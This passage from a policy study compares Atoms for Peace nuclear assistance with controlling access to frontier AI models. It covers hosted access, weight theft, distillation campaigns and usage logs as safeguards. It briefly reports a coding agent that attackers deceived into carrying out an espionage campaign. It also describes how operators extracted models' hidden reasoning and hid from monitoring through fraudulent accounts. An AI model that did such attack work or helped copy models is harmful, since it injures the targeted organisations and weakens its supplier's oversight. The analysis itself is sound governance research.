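The top two rows support both sides of the argument. Countries with an energy programme were about two and a half times as likely to start a weapons programme in a given year, but that amounted to about three extra starts in every 1,000 country-years. No weapons programme started in 776 of the 780 country-years with an energy programme.

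Small annual risks add up, though. If these rates held constant, a country with an energy programme would have about a 14 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme within 30 years, compared with 6 per cent for a country without one. Ten countries running energy programmes for about 32 years would, on average, start one more weapons programme between them than ten countries without energy programmes. A supplier needs these absolute figures, as well as the relative one ("two and a half times as likely"), to decide whether the electricity is worth the risk.

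The bottom two rows use the same 15 starts but count only reactors in operation, which reverses the relationship. Three of the four weapons programmes in countries with energy programmes began while the country was still building its first power reactor. Those three starts occurred in only 188 country-years, a rate of 1.6 per cent a year, which is about eight times the rate for countries with no energy programme.

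Building a first reactor might have tempted these governments or given them cover. It is at least as likely that they became interested in reactors and bombs at about the same time. Iran is one of the three, and its reactor at Bushehr was an abandoned building site when its weapons programme began during the war with Iraq. (Miller's list of countries where the energy programme came first has five names, one more than the table implies. This is probably because the rates compare each start with the reactors a country had a year earlier.)

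Richer countries are more likely to build nuclear power stations and better able to build bombs. Miller therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others constant. Before he allowed for wealth and industry, countries with an energy programme had about 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons programme. This result was on the edge of statistical significance. If there were no real effect, there would be a 9 per cent probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance. Dropping Iran alone raised that probability to 26 per cent.

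When Miller controlled for national income and basic industrial capacity, the factor fell to 1.4. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. In seven of nine versions of the analysis, energy programmes were associated with lower odds, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

Because there are only 15 weapons programmes to explain, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect. Miller acknowledges this, but argues that the strong effect people usually assume should have produced large positive estimates, and most of his are small and negative. His results are good evidence against a large effect of power reactors, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

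Miller's findings do not really contradict Fuhrmann's. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which Way counts as having pursued weapons. Miller's analysis counts these five as having sought a bomb without an energy programme, while Fuhrmann's can count them as having received civilian help, provided the agreements came before the weapons programmes. The same five countries can therefore be used to support opposite conclusions.

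Miller's findings are also of little use for understanding the early years of Atoms for Peace, because no American power reactor was running abroad in 1957, when the United States already had dozens of agreements.

### How one country changes the result

Miller also examined whether an energy programme helps a country that has already decided to pursue weapons. Of the nine countries with energy programmes at the end of their weapons effort, four succeeded: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the eight without energy programmes, three succeeded: China, Israel and North Korea. With so few cases, the difference between success rates of 44 and 37.5 per cent is too small to mean much.

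North Korea could belong in either group. It had long said it wanted nuclear power, and in 2002 an American-led consortium began building it a power reactor under a deal to freeze its plutonium production. Work stopped in 2003, three years before the country's first nuclear test. North Korea kept its own reactors secret for years, and satellite images showed they were not connected to power lines. Miller therefore counts it as having no energy programme.

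Researchers also disagree about which countries had weapons programmes at all. This table shows the share of weapons programmes that succeeded under Way's list and under Bleek's:

| List of weapons programmes | North Korea counted as having | Success with an energy programme | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way | No energy programme | 44% | 37.5% |
| Way | An energy programme | 50% | 28.5% |
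| Bleek | No energy programme | 50% | 60% |
| Bleek | An energy programme | 55% | 50% |

An honest researcher could use the second row to argue that reactors help a country get the bomb, or the third to argue the reverse. On a third list, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, countries without energy programmes succeeded more often, whichever group North Korea was placed in.

### Detection and dependence

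A power reactor makes a bomb technically easier to build, but Miller argues that an energy programme also restrains a country politically, so a bomb does not become much more likely. Other governments watch the country more closely, and it has more to lose from sanctions.

To test the effect on detection, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 4 of the 27 assessments made when the country had a power reactor in operation or under construction, and in 17 of the 33 made when it had none. In Iraq, which had no energy programme, the Central Intelligence Agency found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in 1983. It thought a weapons capability by the 1990s would depend on Iraq getting a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead worked on enrichment, largely in secret.

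But analysts were hardly more accurate about countries with reactors. They got 10 of 27 assessments right, compared with 11 of 33 for countries without reactors, and they overestimated almost half of the programmes in countries with reactors. Power reactors seem to have made American analysts more suspicious without making them better informed. That suspicion might still restrain a government working on a bomb, but it also means more false alarms about governments whose work is going badly. The sample may also be skewed, because it includes only what the United States chose to declassify.

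The United States also sanctioned countries with reactors more often. It had sanctions in force against them in 29 per cent of the years in which they pursued weapons, compared with 8.9 per cent for countries without reactors. Miller found in earlier research that American sanctions alone seldom made a country end a weapons programme it had already started. He suggests that they may still have slowed the work, leaving time for a new government or a better offer.

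Sanctions probably do more to discourage countries that have not yet committed themselves. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, so a government that broke the rules could lose a large part of its electricity supply.

Sweden shows how such dependence can build up. By the early 1960s, its plan to make weapons plutonium in power reactors was in trouble because the reactors used American heavy water, and using them for military purposes would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. In 1963 Swedish officials concluded that light-water reactors made more financial sense, partly because the United States kept enriched uranium cheap to encourage countries to choose them. Choosing these reactors meant buying American fuel and accepting American inspections. Sweden had started its energy programme to prepare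 for a bomb, but the programme's dependence on the United States became one reason not to build one.

Taiwan's officials reasoned similarly in 1977, when most of those at one meeting said they had to accept American demands because the United States controlled their fuel. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering weapons because of the likely effect on Japan's reprocessing plans. Miller concedes that these are easy cases for his argument, since all three countries were friendly with the United States.

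South Africa was a harder case. It used its energy programme to justify an enrichment plant, then used the plant to make uranium for bombs, and American intelligence mostly underestimated the effort. South Africa did face sanctions, but these were also a response to apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving up the weapons would not get the sanctions lifted, so they had little reason to stop.

The restraints Miller describes may also distort his statistics. If reactors attract attention, a government determined to get a bomb may avoid them and build a hidden enrichment plant instead. Energy programmes would then seem safe partly because the most determined governments avoided them.

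### Scientists who can leave

Jacques Hymans argues that foreign help can damage a weapons programme from within. He rejects what he calls the "give-get" model, which assumes that recipients get whatever suppliers give. Suppliers often can't pass on the skill that comes from years of hands-on work. Recipients also depend on scientists, who have their own careers to consider.

Hymans uses the economist Albert Hirschman's theory that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, speak up or stay loyal. A weapons programme needs its best scientists to stay loyal through years of secret work that much of the world disapproves of. Training and contacts abroad make leaving and speaking up more attractive. A physicist with friends in foreign laboratories can more easily get a job there, and so has less to lose by arguing with the government at home.

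His test case is Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito, which received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European countries at a time when suppliers imposed few controls. Hymans finds that Yugoslav scientists' foreign ties made them more likely to object or leave, which hastened the collapse of the nuclear programme. This counts against the idea that help simply adds to a country's ability to build a bomb, since Yugoslavia should then have gained a great deal.

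Yugoslavia is a demanding test of Hymans's theory because it received so much help, but a single case can't show how common the effect is. Civilian cooperation did not stop India or Pakistan, where Raja Ramanna and Munir Ahmad Khan shared their governments' aims and used their foreign training to pursue those aims. Hymans claims only that cooperation held back some countries while it advanced others, and this modest claim is convincing.

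### What would have happened otherwise

The fiftieth anniversary of Eisenhower's speech prompted a dispute about the programme as a whole. Leonard Weiss asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2003 whether Atoms for Peace had accelerated proliferation by helping some countries build more advanced arsenals than they otherwise would have, and concluded that "the answer is yes". Peter Lavoy, writing for the Arms Control Association, called this "correct but somewhat incomplete".

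Lavoy accepts that India and Pakistan would have had a much harder time building weapons without Atoms for Peace. He also thinks American promotion created interest in nuclear research in Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan, which had no nuclear programmes before. But he credits Atoms for Peace with the IAEA, safeguards and the norm against spreading nuclear weapons. In his view, these helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries below ten, when forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s had expected far more.

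The statistical studies can't settle this dispute because they compare countries that received help with countries that did not, and the IAEA and the norm affected both groups. If Atoms for Peace made every country somewhat less likely to build a bomb, the comparison would not show that benefit. Fuhrmann could therefore be right about the recipients while Lavoy is right about the world as a whole.

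Weiss and Lavoy also imagine different alternatives. Weiss imagines a world in which the United States did not provide the help, which is close to continuing the secrecy of 1946. The policy analyst Henry Sokolski makes the same comparison and concludes that nuclear weapons would still have spread, but to fewer countries and much later. He probably overestimates what secrecy would have achieved. Britain and the Soviet Union already had the bomb, and Canada could build India a reactor. Norway, which sold heavy water to Israel, might have sold it to India too, and from 1962 India made some of its own. An American refusal might have delayed CIRUS by only a few years. Keeping reactor and reprocessing research secret could have made more difference, because India drew on that research for decades.

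The amount of American money India received is also a poor measure of how much the United States helped its weapons programme. Lavoy puts American nuclear loans and grants to India between 1954 and 1974 at more than $93 million. Three-quarters of this went to Tarapur, which was under safeguards and did not provide the plutonium for the 1974 explosion. The heavy water for CIRUS cost less than $1.2 million.

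Lavoy's defence depends partly on comparing Atoms for Peace with another alternative, in which the Soviet Union was the only superpower offering help. He argues that the United States ended its secrecy largely because it expected Moscow to be able to share peaceful technology soon. It is hard to know whether a purely Soviet offer would have spread weapons faster. Soviet promises to China were far more reckless than anything in Atoms for Peace. But the Soviet Union later used fuel supplies and safeguards to control its clients, as it tried to do with Romania. It also announced its first sharing programme only in 1955, more than a year after Eisenhower's speech, and might have offered less without an American programme to compete with.

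Lavoy's criticisms suggest one more alternative, a stricter American offer. The 1955 export policy "ordinarily" required recipients to send used fuel to the United States for reprocessing, accept inspection and eventually admit the IAEA. Lavoy writes that American officials enforced these rules too loosely and were too confident that they could control what other countries did. Firmer enforcement would have kept most of the training, research and electricity while closing the route that India took through CIRUS.

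A stricter offer would have worked only if other suppliers had been equally strict, and the main suppliers had no common guidelines until 1976. After Bhabha turned down the American research reactor, India could still get CIRUS from Canada on terms that let it inspect itself, which is the kind of bargaining Gheorghe's market theory predicts.

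## What can be lent and recalled in frontier AI

India could keep making plutonium in CIRUS because the reactor stood on Indian soil and could run on Indian fuel. A supplier of frontier AI can instead keep the model on its own computers, let foreign users send it questions, and cut off their access at any time.

Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until it predicts text well and can carry out tasks. This takes many specialised chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a cluster of 100,000 chips as the normal unit for frontier work and puts its cost at $3 billion to $5 billion. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the finished model, without the training data or the people who trained it. A government could therefore share the model's answers, the machines, the weights or the knowledge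 of how to train, and would give up a different amount of control with each.

### Use without possession

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term "structured access" for letting people use a model without giving them the model itself. At the time, AI researchers were mainly debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can lend the tool and keep the information, much as a keycard lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

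Shevlane doubted that publishing only part of a model could prevent misuse, because users would know either too little to run it or enough to run it however they liked. When Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text, but users could find substitutes online. A developer also can't take information back or stop a recipient from passing it on. The same was true of the AEC's declassified reports.

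Structured access needs two sets of controls. The first governs who may use the model and for what. The second stops users from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the first set. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI approved the applications that other companies built on it, banned uses such as spam, and could block anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane also considered giving users a local copy that would work only with a licence key or a secret code, but thought this less secure. The developer would also have no direct way to monitor how the copy was used.

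Hosted access has since become the usual way to sell frontier models, and governments have started to control it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, another American AI company, that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including customers who used them through other companies' cloud platforms. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July.

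According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators considered this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than chip shipments or weight transfers. It showed that a supplier can recall hosted access within days, whereas the United States has spent decades recovering reactor fuel. The recall was indiscriminate because the order covered even foreigners living in the United States. Refusing service to one country is simpler, and Anthropic already did not sell access in China.

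### Five things a supplier could hand over

| What the supplier provides | What the recipient holds | What the supplier can switch off | What others can copy | What misuse the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Accounts, saved answers, software built around the model | All new use, within days | Some of the model's abilities, through distillation | Queries and answers on its own service |
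| A supplier-run data centre in the recipient's country | The land, the power supply and physical control of the site | The service, though the machines stay where they are | The weights, if someone breaches security | The same as for hosted access, while the supplier runs the site |
| Exported chips | The machines | Future deliveries and support | Not the chips themselves | Very little |
| Model weights | A file of several terabytes | Nothing, unless the file needs a key | The whole model, at almost no cost | Nothing |
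| Training methods and staff | Knowledge | Further help | Anything people remember or write down | Nothing |

A data centre on the recipient's soil gives each side leverage over the other. *Cut Off*, a 2026 essay by Leicht, suggests that American allies offer cheap energy to data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If the company broke its promise, the host country could cut the power, and the company would lose much of its investment. The used fuel at Tarapur gave India similar protection against an American cut-off. Seizing the building would not necessarily give the host a working model, because the supplier could encrypt the weights and keep the key at home. But every new site is another place from which someone might steal the weights, and Leicht warns that many countries have not begun to think about securing their data centres.

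Exported chips resemble a reactor more than fuel. Whoever owns enough of them can run any model they can obtain, or train a new one, just as India could load CIRUS with its own uranium. Ordinary chips keep working without the seller's permission, so the supplier's leverage lies in future sales and builds up over years, as faster chips make the old ones uncompetitive. The recipient can't copy the chips, though. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) explains that even stolen designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which are run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The equivalent of diversion is resale, and the United States has extended its chip controls beyond China to other countries where it thought buyers might pass chips on.

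A supplier gives up the most control when it hands over a model's weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a plan for the United States and its allies to train a frontier model together, with two ways of sharing it. Users in every member country could reach it through one central service, or the partners could transfer it to a licensed organisation in each country, which would serve users there. Local copies would respond faster, and each country could adapt its own. But the central supplier would no longer see how people used the model, and one careless licence holder could leak it to everyone. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson point out in *Position Paper* (2024) that nobody can retract a model once people can download it.

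Weights are also worth stealing. Toner, who runs a technology and security centre at Georgetown University, told senators that copying a file of several terabytes out of a company would be difficult but possible. The thief would get the model's full abilities, and could modify it, without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The owner would still have the original, so checking that the weights were still in place would not reveal the theft.

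Training methods are the hardest to control. Toner testified that a valuable method may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often take such methods to other companies and countries when they change jobs. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. A supplier that trained foreign AI researchers could not take back what they had learned, and neither could the United States after it trained foreign students at Argonne's reactor school. But the researchers would still need a large supply of chips to build a frontier model, just as a chemist who knows reprocessing still needs used fuel.

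### Copying a model through its answers

Hosted access keeps the weights out of the recipient's hands, but it has a leak. Every answer contains a little of what the model can do, and another developer can train a weaker model on a large enough collection of answers. This is distillation. AI companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a problem for a supplier when a competitor does it without permission. Accounts by Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, and in Lambert's newsletter, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, suggest that it works roughly like this:

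1. The developer of the weaker model, the "student", collects prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as fixing software. Lambert puts a typical set at around a million and says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It also tries to get the teacher's reasoning, the step-by-step working that suppliers usually hide.
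3. It throws out poor answers and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
4. It lets the student attempt tasks itself and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This stage, reinforcement learning, takes a great deal of computing, and the student has to produce its own attempts, so saved answers can't replace them.

Distillation therefore can't reproduce a whole model, as Toner stressed. It lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of training.

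Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures in February 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a Senate committee in June that people linked to Alibaba had held about 28.8 million exchanges through some 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

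Shevlane had suggested limiting the number of queries per user to prevent copying. That is not enough, because the Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send.

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, reports that the campaign's operators extracted the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

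It is much harder to tell how much the copying helped. Interconnects estimated that the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Olmo 3, an openly published American model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens at the equivalent stage. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI take the strongest view of distillation's importance. Their joint advisory (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that people have oversold its effect and that Chinese progress would not slow much without it. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

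The two sides disagree even about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but some of their dates are doubtful. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until September. The public evidence best fits Toner's position that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is probably not the main reason they keep up.

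The risk also depends on the recipient. A company with its own chips, researchers and training methods can gain a lot from millions of answers, while a government with none of these would gain much less. Civilian nuclear aid worked similarly, since a country could do more with a research reactor if it also had a reprocessing plant.

### A ministry loses its model

Suppose a ministry gives 2,000 officials hosted access to a foreign model, and each sends it 20 requests a day, 220 days a year. If the supplier cuts the ministry off after two years, its staff will already have had 17.6 million exchanges with the model, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese companies in February 2026.

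The ministry keeps all the model's answers, including translations, reports and draft regulations. The supplier could demand that it delete them, but could not check that no copies remained.

It also keeps its software, though only some of it will still work. A program the model wrote to calculate pensions will run as before, but one that sends each incoming letter to the model for sorting will stop working immediately, and the ministry will have to connect it to another model.

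The officials have learned which tasks to give a model and how to check its answers. Most of that skill carries over to a rival product, though some officials may be out of practice at doing the work without a model.

The ministry could also use its saved exchanges to train a replacement, most cheaply by adapting an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting one to national needs at a few million dollars, and the cost of a government's own computers for running models at tens to low hundreds of millions. The replacement would probably handle routine letters well. It would be worse at unfamiliar problems, because the ministry's exchanges are mostly repetitive and lack the original model's hidden reasoning. The supplier's contract might forbid such training, but the supplier would have trouble detecting it.

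The ministry could also replace its old model more easily as time passed. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months through better methods alone, according to research cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. After two years, or three halvings, matching the model the ministry started with would take about an eighth of the computing, though the ministry would have lost access to the best current models.

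When a research reactor's fuel is returned to its supplier, the operator still has the building, control room, instruments, trained staff and past results, but it can't produce neutrons until it finds more fuel that fits the reactor. That can take years. After Iran lost its American supplier in 1979, the Tehran reactor didn't get a new load until 1993. A ministry that lost access to a hosted AI model could probably switch to another within weeks if anyone would sell it access. If nobody would, and it had no chips, it would lack the hardware to run a model, whereas the reactor operator would still have a reactor.

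Removing used reactor fuel also removes the plutonium in it. The ministry returns nothing, so the AI supplier can end future use but can't recover what past use produced.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds general agreement that the two technologies differ greatly. AI is mostly software, it changes faster, private companies lead it, and governments have not agreed on its dangers as they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn when a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

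The biggest problem with the comparison is that model weights can be copied. Nuclear safeguards rely on uranium being in only one place at a time, so a theft leaves a gap in the stock. A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. Several researchers therefore propose controlling chips, which are physical and come from a few suppliers. Hatz notes that even the researchers who compare chips with uranium see two weaknesses in that comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find hidden ones harder to detect. Nuclear technology also has no real equivalent to the release of trained weights, which would let a country use an advanced model without having the chips to train it.

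The line between civilian and military use is also much less clear for AI. Nuclear technology has long had this problem, but officials could measure how enriched uranium was and write a limit of 20 per cent into an agreement. There is no comparable measure for requests to an AI model. A request to find the security flaws in a program may have the same wording whether it comes from the program's owner or from an attacker.

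In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used a Claude coding agent (a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself) in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The hackers persuaded the agent that it was testing defences, and it did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

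A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model takes time on scarce chips. Leicht calls access "a zero-sum game" and expects competition for it. This scarcity makes a model more like enriched uranium than ordinary software. But a reactor can run for months on one load of fuel, while a hosted model needs the supplier's chips for every answer. The supplier also can't store unused computing time for a shortage, so a country that promised its allies access would have to keep reserving capacity that its own companies wanted.

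The US government owned the uranium it leased to Turkey and Japan, while American companies own today's leading AI models. The government can order these companies to refuse a foreign customer, as it did in June 2026, but it would need their cooperation or new legal powers to guarantee that customer good service for 20 years.

### Usage logs as safeguards

Someone still has to check whether recipients keep their promises. Hatz cites one study's argument that governments could make verification manageable by concentrating on hardware. Hosted access provides a simpler source of evidence because the supplier's computers can record who asked what, and when.

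Such logs have some advantages over nuclear accounts. The supplier keeps them, whereas nuclear inspectors start from records kept by the operator they are checking. The logs are continuous and can include the full text of a request. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also detected the espionage campaign against the 30 organisations, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

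People who expect monitoring can hide from it. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of other customers. A company can report only the campaigns it has found. A government using official accounts would have fewer ways to hide, but it could give the forbidden work to a contractor with an ordinary subscription.

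Logs have two further gaps as safeguards. They cover only one supplier's service, so a country could do its military work on an open-weight model, just as it could once build an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one. Inspectors also can't check logs against a stock, as they can check the books at a plutonium store, because nobody can measure how much of a model's ability has been copied through 17.6 million answers. A supplier can spot suspicious patterns in its logs, but it can't use them to prove that nothing has leaked.

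This monitoring would reduce recipients' privacy. Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers by examining request metadata (information such as where requests come from). A ministry's requests would contain far more, including draft budgets, negotiating positions, citizens' records and weaknesses in its computer networks. A hosted model's operator could learn what a country's officials were planning, whereas a nuclear inspector learns how much plutonium the country has. The operator's government might also demand to see records of the requests.

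Automated filters would reduce the number of requests that people read, but not to zero. If a filter wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the invented ministry's exchanges, the supplier's staff would have 17,600 to review over two years, or 40 every working day. The actual rate could easily be higher. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of similar prompts on a narrow range of subjects, and a ministry using a model to sort letters produces the same pattern. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate customers.

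The three American agencies advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is worth less. A ministry wrongly suspected of distillation might not find out that its answers had been altered. Under Japan's first fuel lease, an analyst acceptable to both governments measured the uranium's enrichment. A ministry could try to check the model in a similar way, with standard test questions, but it might still miss changes that affected only some of its answers.

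Shevlane thought a developer could monitor use while protecting privacy, but left open how fully it could do both. The supplier could keep only the number, size and timing of requests, while the full text stayed in the recipient's country. If the figures looked suspicious, inspectors acceptable to both sides could read a sample of the text, much as Argentina and Brazil check each other's nuclear sites.

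Tracking the number of requests would work better against copying than against weapons work. Copying a model through distillation takes a large number of requests, so it often shows up in the totals. A military planner might need only a few answers, and the supplier would have to read the requests to know what they were for.

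## Offers of AI access in exchange for conditions

Usage logs can serve as safeguards only if the recipient has made a promise that can be checked against them. Since 2025 the United States has made several offers of AI technology, and researchers have proposed others. These offers differ in what the supplier gives, what it asks in return, who checks compliance, and what happens if the recipient breaks its promise.

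### The AI diffusion rule

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule. Companies would need a licence to export advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most powerful private models, to any country. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could keep buying chips freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could expect a refusal. Each of the others could import up to about 50,000 of the advanced chips of the time, according to a White House fact sheet, not counting small orders.

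A country in the middle group could double its limit to 100,000 chips if its government agreed to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States. A company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. The limits gave Washington something to offer in return for these promises, which mainly concerned smuggling and theft. Governments did not have to regulate their own AI developers.

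The middle group included Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India. When Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, it complained that Biden had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Companies were due to start complying two days later, so nobody enforced the rule. It remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's chip regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it.

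### The American AI Exports Program

Trump's government put more effort into selling American AI abroad. An executive order of 23 July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program as part of an effort to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide" (quoted in CyberScoop). According to *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, struggled to sort through the many American products, while Chinese companies sold simple, complete packages.

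The International Trade Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025 and took proposals from April to June 2026. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited companies to form groups that could supply everything a foreign buyer needed: chips and data centres, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications.

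At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. No member or local partner may be based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", in practice mainly China. A foreign company such as France's Mistral can supply the model only by special exception, and only for its home market.

Each consortium must also describe how it will protect privacy and secure its software, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it will follow. The call for proposals contains no other safety requirements. Its eligibility rules and selection criteria do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, and the buyer's government does not have to regulate AI, renounce any use of it or admit inspectors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required guarantees from the recipient, but nearly all the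 conditions in this call apply to the sellers. Ordinary export law still applies, so a consortium may need a licence that restricts who can use its chips.

In return, American officials may promote a consortium's package to foreign governments, review its export licences faster and refer it to federal lenders, though the agency guarantees none of this.

The agency received 78 applications. Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but former officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the government now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

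Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of the consortia. Its package runs AI agents on Salesforce's cloud, using models from Salesforce and other companies. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The selection does not commit any country to buy, so later contracts will determine the terms that foreign governments accept. A further phase, due to open on 30 November, will let companies seek support for a single deal without supplying the whole package.

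The government has limited means of influencing these deals. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the two main federal lenders have about $305 billion over six years for projects of every kind. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway, and want the government to treat it as economic statecraft.

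IFP recommends favouring cloud services run by American companies when the customer is not a close ally. These companies would keep control of the chips and could revoke access. IFP also suggests giving buyers tools to test American models themselves, which might make them less suspicious.

GPPi expects Washington to use access as both "carrot and stick". Washington could require a country to buy the rest of an American package to get restricted chips or models, or offer concessions on other matters if the country chose American technology over Chinese. These conditions would serve trade and foreign policy more than safety.

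### Chips for Qatar, and penalties for everyone else

The US government makes firmer demands when it licenses chips. In a deal announced on 23 November 2026, it agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 will go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies run there. QAI alone could receive twice as many chips as the diffusion rule would ordinarily have allowed the whole country.

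In return, the chips' users must control physical and remote access to them and verify their customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, will monitor compliance. The announcement mentions no penalty for a breach and no rules about what kinds of models Qatar may train. The bureau can refuse further licences and punish companies that break export law, but QAI's chips would still be in Qatar. The American-run data centres would be easier to control, because their operators could stop serving a customer.

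A week earlier, the bureau had threatened to penalise countries that had made no promises. Its new regulation is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they are not allowed to buy. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

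The regulation also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they file reports. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, make American chips harder for it to get or blacklist the companies involved. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the new conditions apply to existing business, as Congress's nuclear export conditions did in 1978.

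These American measures require recipients to protect against theft and diversion, but none requires them to make AI safer. The exports programme is also meant to win market share from China.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, has proposed a bargain much closer to Eisenhower's and named it after Atoms for Peace. His *Chips for Peace* (Lawfare, 2024) describes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI in their own countries to protect public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use measures such as export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments.

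The benefits would partly "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". The agreement would depend on the members' ability to deny chips and data centres to countries that did not comply. O'Keefe compares the role of chips and data centres to that of highly enriched uranium in nuclear regulation.

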